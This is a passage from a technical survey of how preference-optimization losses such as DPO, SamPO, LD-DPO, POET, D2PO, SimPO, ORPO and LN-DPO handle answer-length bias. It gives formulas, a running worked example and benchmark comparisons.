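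The formula probably applies to both models, because Liu and colleagues state that only the shared length counts when $\alpha$ is 0, which is true only if both are treated the same way. In that case, the 400-token answer in the example has a reward of 0.1 × (200 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 200 × 0.05) = 1.5 when $\alpha$ is 0.5. The 200-token answer keeps its reward of 1.0. The margin is +0.5 if the longer answer won and −0.5 if it lost, half of DPO's margin in each case.

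### Tuning alpha

Liu and colleagues trained three model families on UltraFeedback and found that the best $\alpha$ was 0.3 for Llama2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. It was 0.1 to 0.2 lower for versions that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning.

Surplus tokens also have content, so an $\alpha$ of 0 is not best. If the 400-token answer won because of a worked example in its second half, a loss that ignores that half cannot reward the example. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers became much shorter as $\alpha$ fell from 1 to 0.5, but their length changed little from 0.5 to 0. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench peaked at 0.5.

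Liu and colleagues define a model's length sensitivity as 1 minus its best $\alpha$ and infer that stronger models are less sensitive. If the inference is right, their own length measurements should show that DPO lengthens the answers of Llama2-13B-Chat the most.

| Model | Best alpha | MT-Bench score before training | Tokens before, AlpacaEval 2 | Tokens after DPO | Tokens after SamPO | Tokens after LD-DPO |
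|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 0.3 | 6.35 | 452 | 487 (+8%) | 484 | 449 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.5 | 7.36 | 326 | 393 (+21%) | 368 | 308 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 0.6 | 7.95 | 373 | 437 (+17%) | 399 | 356 |

DPO lengthened this model's answers the least, and the surplus tokens affect its log-probability gap only slightly more than they affect Llama-3's (19.7 against 18.4). The best $\alpha$ is chosen by benchmark results, so it may depend on how much a model can learn from the surplus text as well as on how readily its answers grow. The three model families differ in size, tokenizer and earlier training, so comparing them cannot separate these explanations.

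The table also shows that LD-DPO's answers are shorter than SamPO's, even though LD-DPO with an $\alpha$ of 0.5 keeps half of the length effect in the worked example and SamPO removes all of it. On AlpacaEval 2, LD-DPO's answers were shorter than the starting model's in all six settings, including the three less trained versions, while SamPO's length fell between the starting model's and DPO's. The number of counted tokens therefore does not determine how long the trained model's answers will be.

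An ablation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives a clue. Liu and colleagues reduced the weight of the surplus only in chosen answers, only in rejected answers, or in both:

| Surplus reduced in | Tokens, AlpacaEval 2 | Tokens, MT-Bench | Tokens, Arena-Hard | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (DPO) | 393 | 323 | 560 | 40.2% |
| Chosen answers | 352 | 302 | 526 | 43.4% |
| Rejected answers | 351 | 283 | 523 | 42.2% |
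| Both | 308 | 247 | 485 | 44.0% |

Only one answer in a pair can have surplus tokens, so reducing the surplus in chosen answers and reducing it in rejected answers affect different pairs, and the resulting reductions in length roughly add up. The effect for chosen answers is easy to explain, because training no longer raises the probability of as many tokens in long answers. It is surprising that the change to rejected answers also shortens outputs, since it weakens the push away from long text and should, if anything, make answers longer.

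The explanation may be that short chosen answers tend to lose probability along with long rejected ones. In the example, the 200-token winner starts to lose probability when the cosine similarity between gradients reaches a threshold. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 raises that threshold from 0.5–0.7 to 0.67–0.89, so more short winners gain probability from their own pairs. If the implementation modified only the policy's likelihood, the extra weight on short winners would have a similar effect.

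### Truncating both answers

LD-DPO with an $\alpha$ of 0 amounts to cutting off the longer answer where the shorter one ends. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this cut in the training data and leave the loss unchanged. Their method, prefix-oriented equal-length training (POET), counts as many tokens as SamPO but always takes them from the start of each answer.

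The argument for POET is that a model's early tokens are the most uncertain and a poor opening affects everything after it, yet DPO gives every token the same weight. The POET paper proves that training on beginnings of equal length leads to the same optimal policy as training on whole answers, provided the preferences between beginnings take the value of the best continuation into account. Existing datasets only have preferences between whole answers, so POET reuses those labels and relies on truncation not reversing them.

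To test this, Xiao and colleagues truncated the answers in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points, had a model complete each truncated answer several times, and scored the results with a reward model. The chosen answers' lead appeared early and then grew more and more slowly. In a second test, they truncated only the longer answer in each pair, had a model complete it, and compared the result with the intact shorter answer. The original ranking held in 91.4% of cases on UltraFeedback, and in 93.8% and 98.5% on two sets of answers written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last figure is somewhat inflated, because the reward model that checked the ranking had also labeled those pairs.

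POET shortened DPO's answers to AlpacaEval 2 by 11% to 19% in four models. However, it leaves one source of length bias in place, because it counts the shorter answer's end-of-sequence token but not the longer one's. When the longer answer is preferred, training therefore makes the model less likely to stop where the shorter answer ends, and no end-of-sequence token in the preferred answer offsets this.

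### Reducing the weight of later tokens

POET weights all tokens equally up to the cut. D2PO, which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, introduced, uses a gradual decline instead. It multiplies the log-ratio of token $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so the decay applies to the policy and the reference model alike:

$$m_{\text{D2PO}} = \beta \sum_{t=0}^{|y_w|-1} \gamma^t \rho_t(y_w) - \beta \sum_{t=0}^{|y_l|-1} \gamma^t \rho_t(y_l)$$

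With the recommended $\gamma$ of 0.98, the weight halves about every 34 tokens and is below 0.02 by token 200. However long an answer is, its weights add up to at most 50. The table compares the methods on the running example, with D2PO's decay starting at the first token of the answer:

| Method | Weighted tokens in the long answer | Reward, 400 tokens | Reward, 200 tokens | Margin if the longer answer won |
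|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 400 | 2.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| SamPO | 200, drawn at random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 on average |
| LD-DPO, alpha 0.5 | 300 | 1.50 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| POET | 200, from the start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| D2PO, gamma 0.98 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.004 |

D2PO nearly removes the effect of length on the margin, but it also shrinks the rewards, which acts like a smaller beta. By default, Shao and colleagues start the decay at the beginning of the prompt, which worked better than starting it at the answer. A 100-token prompt then multiplies every weight in both answers by a further 0.13, so pairs with long prompts have a much smaller effective beta.

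The effect on length is inconsistent. Shao and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback's original answers and on answers the models had written themselves, with a beta of 0.1. On AlpacaEval 2, average lengths in characters were:

| Model | Training answers | DPO | D2PO, gamma 0.98 | D2PO, gamma 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback's | 1,880 | 1,954 | 2,113 |
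| Gemma-2-9B | UltraFeedback's | 1,546 | 1,746 | 1,929 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | UltraFeedback's | 1,821 | 1,778 | 2,017 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Model's own | 1,971 | 1,705 | 1,832 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Model's own | 1,737 | 1,950 | 2,034 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Model's own | 2,081 | 1,853 | 2,167 |

D2PO shortened answers in only three of the six comparisons with a $\gamma$ of 0.98, and a $\gamma$ of 0.95, which makes the weights decay faster, gave longer answers than 0.98 every time. This is probably because the end-of-sequence token comes last, where the weight is smallest. At the end of a 200-token answer, its weight is 0.018 with a $\gamma$ of 0.98 and about 0.00004 with 0.95, so training hardly affects when the model stops.

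The smaller effective beta may also contribute. When Shao and colleagues lowered DPO's beta to 0.01 for Gemma-2-9B trained on its own answers, the average answer was 1,948 characters long, about the same as with D2PO. For the other two models, D2PO's answers were clearly shorter than those from low-beta DPO, so the smaller beta cannot be the whole explanation.

### Where quality lies in an answer

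Each of these methods suits a different assumption about where in the text the two answers differ in quality. Random sampling loses little if the difference is spread evenly. Truncation works only if the difference appears by the end of the shorter answer, and exponential decay only if it appears within the first hundred tokens or so. LD-DPO is a compromise that still counts later text but gives it less weight.

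Shao and colleagues support their assumption by observing that DPO changes a model's predictions most at early positions. This is weak evidence about quality, because later tokens are easier to predict from the text before them, with probabilities of up to 0.9, so training has less to change. Their experiments with a $\gamma$ slightly above 1, which favors late tokens, provide stronger evidence. Results were generally worse than with DPO, and two of the three models collapsed during training in at least one run.

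Xiao and colleagues separated the effect of position from the effect of equal length. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on truncated answers and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. In one series they kept a fixed share of each answer, so an answer twice as long as the other stayed twice as long. In the other, they first cut both answers to the same length and then kept a share of each.

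| Share kept | Length-controlled win rate, unequal lengths | Length-controlled win rate, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| 50% | 17.2% | 24.9% |
| 75% | 16.2% | 26.7% |
| 100% | 12.9% | 24.7% |

Using the first quarter of the shared length worked almost as well as using all of it, so early tokens evidently contain much of the information about which answer is preferred. But keeping only early tokens helped far less when the lengths remained unequal. On the same model, SamPO used tokens from anywhere in the answer and reached 22.4%, which gave it about four fifths of POET's gain over DPO. Equal token counts seem to matter more than the choice of tokens, at least for this model and dataset. D2PO reached only 15.1%, and its answers were longer than DPO's.

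A token's position matters more when an answer's first words decide the outcome. Xiao and colleagues trained two models to prefer safer answers and tested them on 500 harmful requests, where safe and unsafe answers differ mainly in whether they open with a refusal. POET raised the share of safe answers from 45.2% to 82.1% for Mistral and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama-3-8B.

Truncation can also hurt performance. With SimPO, a related loss that averages over tokens, it lowered the length-controlled win rate by 2.8 points on the Llama-3 dataset where 93.8% of rankings survived truncation, but raised it by 2.0 points on the one where 98.5% did. Xiao and colleagues conclude that POET depends on rankings surviving truncation. Yet UltraFeedback had the lowest survival rate, 91.4%, and POET improved the Mistral model's SimPO result there by 4.2 points. They suggest that the model used to complete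 the truncated answers differed too much from the models that wrote them, so the true survival rate on UltraFeedback may be higher. The dataset on which POET lowered the win rate also had the smallest difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers, which leaves less of a difference to detect in their openings.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that POET may not suit tasks such as mathematics, where the final answer can decide which solution is better. If the longer of two solutions fails only in its last line, POET's truncation always removes the error. SamPO keeps each token of the error with a probability equal to the shorter solution's length divided by the longer's. LD-DPO always includes the error, but gives it less weight.

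## SimPO: rewarding the average log-probability per token

SamPO and LD-DPO change how many tokens count, but they still compare the policy with a reference model. SimPO (Meng et al., 2024) doesn't use a reference model. Its reward for an answer is beta times the average log-probability that the policy gives to the answer's tokens.

### The case for dropping the reference model

SimPO drops the reference model partly to save time and memory, since DPO normally runs every answer through two models. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, SimPO took about 20% less time than DPO and used about 10% less memory per GPU. They acknowledge that DPO could use as little memory if developers ran the reference model separately, but this is not standard practice.

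Meng and colleagues also point to a mismatch between training and use. DPO rewards an answer for gaining probability relative to the reference model, but the trained model generates text using only its own probabilities. They found that in almost half of the UltraFeedback pairs where DPO's implicit reward ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one, the chosen answer had the lower average log-probability. SimPO's reward always ranks answers in the same order as their average log-probability.

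How much the mismatch matters is debatable. Beam search, a decoding method that tracks several candidate answers at once, ranks them by average log-probability. The models in these experiments instead wrote their benchmark answers by sampling or by taking the most probable token at each step, and neither procedure compares whole answers. A good answer may also be worded less predictably than a bad one, in which case DPO can make it more likely than before and still leave it less predictable than the bad one.

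### Why a plain sum fails

The simplest way to remove the reference model is to delete its terms from the DPO loss, which leaves the difference between the two answers' summed log-probabilities. In the running example, suppose the average log-probability per token for both answers is −1.0 under the policy and −1.05 under the reference model, which gives the usual log-ratio of 0.05 per token.

| Reward | 400-token answer | 200-token answer | Margin if the longer answer won | Margin if the shorter answer won |
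|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, beta 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Plain sum, beta 0.1 | −40 | −20 | −20 | +20 |
| Average, beta 2 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |

Every token adds a negative number to the plain sum of log-probabilities, so the longer answer starts with a much lower sum. If the longer answer was preferred, training can close the gap by raising its average log-probability from about −1 to −0.5, which takes the typical token's probability from 37% to 61%. Meng and colleagues argue that this inflates the probabilities of long sequences and can make the model degenerate.

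With the plain sum, a pair gets a gradient weight of almost exactly 1 when the longer answer won (a margin of −20) and about two billionths when the shorter answer won (a margin of +20). A preference for the shorter answer therefore counts as already learned, and the model trains almost entirely on pairs with longer winners.

As noted earlier, the reference model's log-probability also falls with length, which spares DPO most of this problem. Rearranging the DPO margin shows by how much:

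$$m = \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big] - \beta\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

If the longer answer won, the first term is −20 and the second is −21, so the margin is +1. Subtracting the second term, which comes from the reference model, reduces the effect of length to a twentieth and reverses its sign. Meng and colleagues describe this term as a target that differs from pair to pair, as do Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*. The normalization is only partial because the remaining length effect grows as the policy moves away from the reference model.

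### The loss and its gradient

Write $\bar\ell(y)$ for the average log-probability of an answer's tokens:

$$\bar\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\bar\ell(y_w) - \beta\,\bar\ell(y_l) - \gamma\big)\Big]$$

The target margin $\gamma$ is a positive constant, the amount by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's. The gradient is

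$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[s\,\Big(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big)\Big], \qquad s = \sigma\big(\gamma - \beta\,\bar\ell(y_w) + \beta\,\bar\ell(y_l)\big)$$

When both averages are −1.0 and $\gamma$ is 1.6, the weight $s$ is 0.83 whichever answer won. Each token of the 400-token answer counts half as much as each token of the 200-token answer, so the upward and downward pushes have the same total weight. At the start of DPO training, by contrast, the longer answer's push has twice the weight of the shorter one's.

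Suppose the longer answer won and has an average log-probability per token of −0.8, while the shorter one has −1.1. With a beta of 2, the rewards are −1.6 and −2.2, so SimPO ranks the pair correctly and gives it a weight of 0.73. If the shorter answer had won, SimPO would rank the pair wrongly and give it a weight of 0.90. The summed log-probabilities are −320 for the longer answer and −220 for the shorter one, so ranking by the sum would put the longer answer lower in both cases.

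Dividing by length gives both answers the same total token weight, but their gradients can still differ in size. Because token gradients partly cancel, the longer answer's average gradient can be about 1.4 times smaller.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, interpret the missing reference model as a uniform one, which assigns every token equal probability. This interpretation is exact for average log-probabilities, because a uniform model over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens gives every answer an average of $-\log V$, which cancels when one answer's average is subtracted from another's. The uniform model's summed log-probabilities would cancel only between answers of equal length.

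SimPO also has no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence still stayed fairly small, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of language models. They warn that a model trained without such a penalty could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate.

### RRHF and ORPO

Two earlier methods already averaged over tokens. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, ranked several answers to a prompt by average log-probability. For a single pair, their loss is

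$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RRHF}} = \max\big(0,\; \bar\ell(y_l) - \bar\ell(y_w)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The first term is zero when the chosen answer has the higher average, so it only corrects pairs that the model ranks wrongly. The second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the best answer. Yuan and colleagues left out the margin used in an earlier ranking loss because results were good without it and tuning it took time.

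Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, turned the average into a typical per-token probability $P$ and compared the odds of the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\Big(\log \frac{P(y_w)}{1-P(y_w)} - \log \frac{P(y_l)}{1-P(y_l)}\Big), \qquad P(y) = e^{\bar\ell(y)}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuning loss and $\lambda$ weights the comparison. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata et al., 2024) shows that when the two averages are close, the second term is nearly SimPO's loss with no target margin and a beta of $1/(1-P(y_l))$, which is about 1.6 for an average of −1.0. RRHF used length normalization almost a year before ORPO, though *AlphaPO* (2025) credits ORPO with introducing it.

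SimPO omits the fine-tuning term that both methods include. When Meng and colleagues added one to SimPO for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, although math scores improved.

### What happens without normalization

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in two setups. In the Base setup, the models started with only supervised fine-tuning and then learned from the answers already in the UltraFeedback dataset. In the Instruct setup, the models were already instruction-tuned and learned from their own answers. Each model wrote five answers per prompt, and the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest formed a preference pair.

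For the two Mistral models, they removed one component of SimPO at a time. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2:

| Loss | Length-controlled, Base | Raw, Base | Characters, Base | Length-controlled, Instruct | Raw, Instruct | Characters, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 1,868 | 32.1% | 34.8% | 2,193 |
| Without normalization | 11.9% | 13.2% | 2,345 | 19.1% | 19.7% | 2,067 |
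| Without target margin | 16.8% | 14.3% | – | 30.9% | 34.2% | – |
| DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 1,477 | 26.8% | 24.9% | 1,808 |

The SimPO paper does not name a unit for length, but it must be characters, except for the Arena-Hard lengths, which are evidently in tokens. The paper reports an average of 1,920 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before training, whereas Lu and colleagues counted 421 tokens for that model on the same benchmark.

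Without length normalization, SimPO gave both the Base and Instruct models lower length-controlled win rates than DPO did. Meng and colleagues found long, repetitive passages in the output. On Arena-Hard, removing the normalization lengthened the Base model's answers from 699 to 851 tokens and the Instruct model's from 539 to 679. But on AlpacaEval 2, the Instruct model's answers became slightly shorter and its win rate still fell sharply, so longer answers cannot be the only harm from removing normalization.

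A more recent result casts doubt on how much normalization matters. Liao and colleagues also ran SimPO without normalization and reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.5% on Mistral-Instruct, far above the earlier 19.1%. On Llama-3-Instruct they reached 42.4%, against 44.7% with normalization. Their normalized scores are identical to those Meng and colleagues had published, so the normalized and unnormalized scores may come from different setups. The choice of beta could explain much of the gap between the two unnormalized results on Mistral-Instruct. A sum over 300 tokens is 300 times as large as the average, so a beta that suits averages makes the summed rewards very large, and the collapse in the original ablation may partly reflect this badly scaled loss.

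Meng and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between average log-probability and length on held-out answers. It was 0.82 without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO's intermediate value is consistent with its reference model partly normalizing for length. The fine-tuned starting model had a correlation close to SimPO's, so SimPO probably did not introduce this correlation. Some correlation is expected anyway, because later tokens are easier to predict and long answers contain more of them.

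The SimPO paper then compared pairs with different gaps in length between the chosen and rejected answers. After training with length normalization, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token whether it was longer or shorter than the rejected one. Without normalization, the chosen answer had the *lower* average when it was shorter. This is expected, because when the reward is a plain sum of log-probabilities, pairs with a shorter chosen answer get gradient weights near zero, and the model hardly trains on them.

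### Longer answers despite normalization

In most of the original experiments, SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's. *AlphaPO* nevertheless states that SimPO beats DPO without increasing response length, and *SteadyThought* (2026), which applies preference training to reasoning, calls SimPO an effective remedy for length bias. The table gives the average response length in characters on AlpacaEval 2. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) sums the token log-probabilities without dividing by length, uses no reference model, and adds a fine-tuning term.

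| Model | Before training | DPO | R-DPO | CPO | SimPO | SimPO against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 914 | 1,477 | 1,335 | 1,827 | 1,868 | +26% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1,676 | 1,808 | 1,784 | 3,245 | 2,193 | +21% |
| Llama-3-Base | 1,082 | 1,585 | 1,529 | 2,495 | 1,795 | +13% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1,920 | 1,883 | 1,854 | 2,166 | 1,825 | −3% |

Normalization removes an incentive to write more, but it does not reward writing less. Two answers with the same average log-probability get the same reward at any length, so a model gains nothing by stopping early. R-DPO does impose brevity, because its objective charges for every token, and its answers were shorter than DPO's in all four settings. (This also suggests that the R-DPO code behind these results used the correct sign.)

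If annotators prefer a 400-token answer because it covers more, SimPO still makes that answer's tokens more probable, including openings and list structures that tend to lead to long answers. Meng and colleagues note a strong length bias in the preference data for Mistral-Base, which may explain part of that model's growth in response length. It cannot explain the growth in Mistral-Instruct, whose chosen and rejected answers were of similar length.

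As further evidence that SimPO barely exploits length, Meng and colleagues say that its length-controlled win rate is always higher than its raw one. But in their own results, Mistral-Instruct has a length-controlled rate of 32.1% and a raw rate of 34.8%. The test is also weak, because the correction compares the length of a model's answers with that of GPT-4 Turbo's answers, not with that of the model's own answers before SimPO training. Mistral-Base doubled the length of its answers under SimPO, and its length-controlled rate was still higher than its raw rate.

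SimPO seems to consistently produce shorter answers than DPO when training Llama-3-Instruct. Using preference pairs from a stronger reward model, Meng and colleagues measured answer lengths of 1,777 characters for SimPO and 2,000 for DPO. Zhao and colleagues trained the same model on similarly built data and measured 1,730 and 1,989 characters after one epoch. After three epochs with retuned settings, the lengths rose to 1,843 for SimPO and 2,284 for DPO.

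### The target margin

The target margin $\gamma$ is the same for every pair, so it does not depend directly on length. It makes SimPO keep training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The target difference in average log-probability is $\gamma/\beta$, which means the chosen answer's typical token probability should be $e^{\gamma/\beta}$ times the rejected one's.

| Setting | Beta | Gamma | Gamma / beta | Factor |
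|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, stronger reward model | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.3 |

Removing the margin lowered Mistral-Base's score by 4.7 points and Mistral-Instruct's by only 1.2, because the best margin for Mistral-Instruct was already close to zero.

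SimPO keeps widening the gap in average log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers even after it reaches the target, $\gamma/\beta$. The weight on a pair's gradient is still 0.5 at the target, and it falls to 0.12 only when the difference in rewards exceeds $\gamma$ by 2. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of confident errors in trained models, objects that SimPO widens the gap whether or not the chosen answer is factually correct, though it describes the widening as stopping at $\gamma/\beta$.

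As Meng and colleagues raised the target margin $\gamma$, the model's reward ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Raising $\gamma$ also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen answers. This may be because a log-probability cannot rise above zero but can fall without limit, so a model can meet a large target margin more easily by making rejected answers less likely than by making chosen answers more likely. Chosen answers that resemble the rejected ones then lose probability too.

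The gradient weights may also explain the decline. Without a margin, a pair that the model ranks correctly, with a reward difference of +1, has a weight of 0.27, and a pair that it ranks wrongly, with a difference of −1, has a weight of 0.73. With a $\gamma$ of 1.6, the weights are 0.65 and 0.93, and with a $\gamma$ of 5, they are 0.98 and nearly 1. A very large margin thus gives learned and unlearned pairs almost the same weight, and DPO could also degenerate if it did not weight them differently.

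Adding a target margin $\gamma$ to DPO does not help. Zhao and colleagues found that the win rate fell steadily as the margin grew. Meng and colleagues found almost no change in the length-controlled win rate on Mistral-Base (15.2% against 15.1%) and a drop from 26.8% to 23.0% on Mistral-Instruct. Zhao and colleagues conclude that $\gamma$ acts as a substitute for the reference model. It has the same effect as a reference model whose average log-probability per token is higher for the chosen answer by the same amount in every pair, and DPO already has a real reference model, for which the difference varies from pair to pair.

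### Successors that change the margin or the length term

Several later methods keep SimPO's averaged reward but vary the margin from pair to pair. AlphaDPO calculates part of the margin from the policy's and the reference model's likelihoods. *SP^2DPO* points out that a pair's margin therefore changes during training. Two newer methods differ on which pairs get the larger margin. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) give it to pairs with a large difference in reward in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, and give a smaller one to ambiguous pairs, whose labels may be wrong. Liao and colleagues give the larger margin to ambiguous pairs because they argue that the model still has something to learn from them.

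Compared with a fixed margin, the method of Sun and colleagues raised SimPO's length-controlled win rate by 1.1 to 1.9 points on three models and by 5.7 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Liao and colleagues report gains of 0.8 to 6.0 points over the published SimPO scores. But when Li and colleagues reran SimPO on Mistral-Base, they got 17.7% instead of the published 21.5%. That difference is larger than many of these gains, so the results do not settle which margin rule is better.

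The rule of Liao and colleagues may also bring length back in. They measure how clear a pair is by its pointwise mutual information, which is how much more probable each answer is with the prompt than without it:

$$\gamma(x,y_w,y_l) = 0.3 + 1.3\, e^{-\max(0,\,\Delta)}, \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}$$

Both logarithms are summed over tokens and not divided by length, so the longer answer will usually have the larger one. Pairs with a longer winner would tend toward the minimum margin of 0.3, and pairs with a shorter winner would get the maximum of 1.6. If the averages are equal, the weights are 0.57 and 0.83, which favors short answers, as R-DPO does.

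Li and colleagues build such a tilt in deliberately. Their method, LMPO, subtracts an additional margin based on

$$M = (1-p_w)\big(1-(p_w-p_l)^5\big), \qquad p(y) = \exp\Big(\bar\ell(y)\,\frac{|y_w|+|y_l|}{2|y|}\Big)$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the values of $p$ for the two answers. The length factor raises $p$ for the longer answer and lowers it for the shorter one. In the running example, with both averages at −1.0, $p$ is 0.47 for the long answer and 0.22 for the short one. $M$ is 0.53 if the longer answer won and 0.78 if the shorter one did. LMPO then standardizes $M$ and scales it, and the larger margin gives pairs with shorter winners more weight.

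On AlpacaEval 2, LMPO shortened answers by 12% to 25% compared with SimPO in three settings and left their length unchanged on Llama-3-Instruct. It raised the length-controlled win rate from 17.7% to 20.9% on Mistral-Base and hardly changed it elsewhere. On Arena-Hard, however, LMPO lengthened Llama-3-Base's answers, which averaged 1,114 tokens compared with 877 under SimPO.

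## Dividing by length while keeping the reference model

Length-normalized DPO (LN-DPO) divides DPO's reward by the answer's length, as SimPO does, but keeps the reference model, which SimPO drops. An answer's reward is therefore beta times its average log-ratio per token. Several open models have been trained with LN-DPO instead of plain DPO.

### The LN-DPO loss

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave the method its name in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*. At about the same time, Meng and colleagues added a test of the same loss to the SimPO paper. The loss is

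$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,a(y_w) - \beta\,a(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad a(y) = \frac{h_\theta(x,y)}{|y|}$$

where $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the log-ratio of the whole answer, as in DPO, and $a(y)$ is its average per token.

In the running example, the 400-token answer has a log-ratio of 20 and the 200-token answer has a log-ratio of 10. Dividing each by its own length gives 0.05 for both, so the margin is zero whichever answer won. DPO's margin was +1.0 if the longer answer won and −1.0 if the shorter one did.

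*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) repeats the usual argument for normalization, that the implicit reward tends to grow with length. As shown earlier, this requires positive log-ratios. Ahrabian and colleagues argue instead that the reward's variance grows with length. If the log-ratios of individual tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, their sum has a standard deviation of 10 over 400 tokens and 7.1 over 200. Dividing by length overcorrects this, because the averages have standard deviations of 0.025 and 0.035, which makes the shorter answer's reward the noisier one.

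Ahrabian and colleagues also point out that LN-DPO resembles SimPO with a target margin that varies from pair to pair. The reference model sets this margin:

$$\gamma(x,y_w,y_l) = \beta\big[\bar\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w) - \bar\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big]$$

Here $\bar\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the average log-probability per token under the reference model. If the reference model already favors the chosen answer, the policy has to favor it more strongly. If the reference model favors the rejected answer, the margin is negative, and the policy can reach the same loss with a smaller gap between the two answers. Ahrabian and colleagues expect this to make LN-DPO less sensitive to wrong labels than SimPO, presumably because mislabeled pairs more often have a negative margin, but they did not test this separately.

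### Why beta must be larger

An average over several hundred tokens is several hundred times smaller than the sum, so a beta that suits DPO is far too small for LN-DPO. The table gives margins for the two answers in the running example, with different log-ratios:

| Log-ratio per token, chosen and rejected | DPO, beta 0.1, longer answer won | DPO, beta 0.1, shorter answer won | LN-DPO, beta 0.1 | LN-DPO, beta 5 | LN-DPO, beta 30 |
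|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 and +0.05 | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.05 and −0.05 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.01 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| −0.02 and −0.08 | +0.8 | +2.8 | +0.006 | +0.3 | +1.8 |

With a beta of 0.1, every LN-DPO margin stays close to zero, so every pair keeps a weight of about 0.5. To reach a margin of 2, the chosen answer's average log-ratio would have to exceed the rejected one's by 20 per token. The loss therefore never down-weights pairs the model has already learned, and training keeps pushing the two answers in each pair apart. This happens even though the gradients are small, because the Adam optimizers common in this work rescale them.

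Multiplying DPO's beta of 0.1 by the pair's mean length gives a beta of 30, which restores the original scale. In practice, the ratio between the LN-DPO and DPO betas varies widely. Ahrabian and colleagues got the best balance of performance and stability from DPO with a beta of 0.05, while most of their best LN-DPO models used a beta between 1 and 2. Their models' answers averaged only about 100 tokens. Zhao and colleagues used 0.01 for DPO and 10 for LN-DPO, though they also used a higher learning rate with LN-DPO.

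Too small a beta can lower a model's benchmark scores. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, includes four LN-DPO runs that differ only in beta. The starting model's average benchmark score was 55.7. After three epochs, the average was 46.8 with a beta of 2, 53.4 with 5, 55.2 with 10 and 55.7 with 15.

The longer the answers, the more a small relative difference in length can distort plain DPO. Suppose two reasoning traces have 10,000 and 8,000 tokens, each with an average log-ratio of 0.05 per token. With a beta of 0.1, DPO's margin is +10 if the longer trace won and −10 if the shorter one did, so the pair's weight is about 0.00005 in the first case and almost 1 in the second. LN-DPO's margin is again zero in both cases.

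### What remains of the KL-penalized objective

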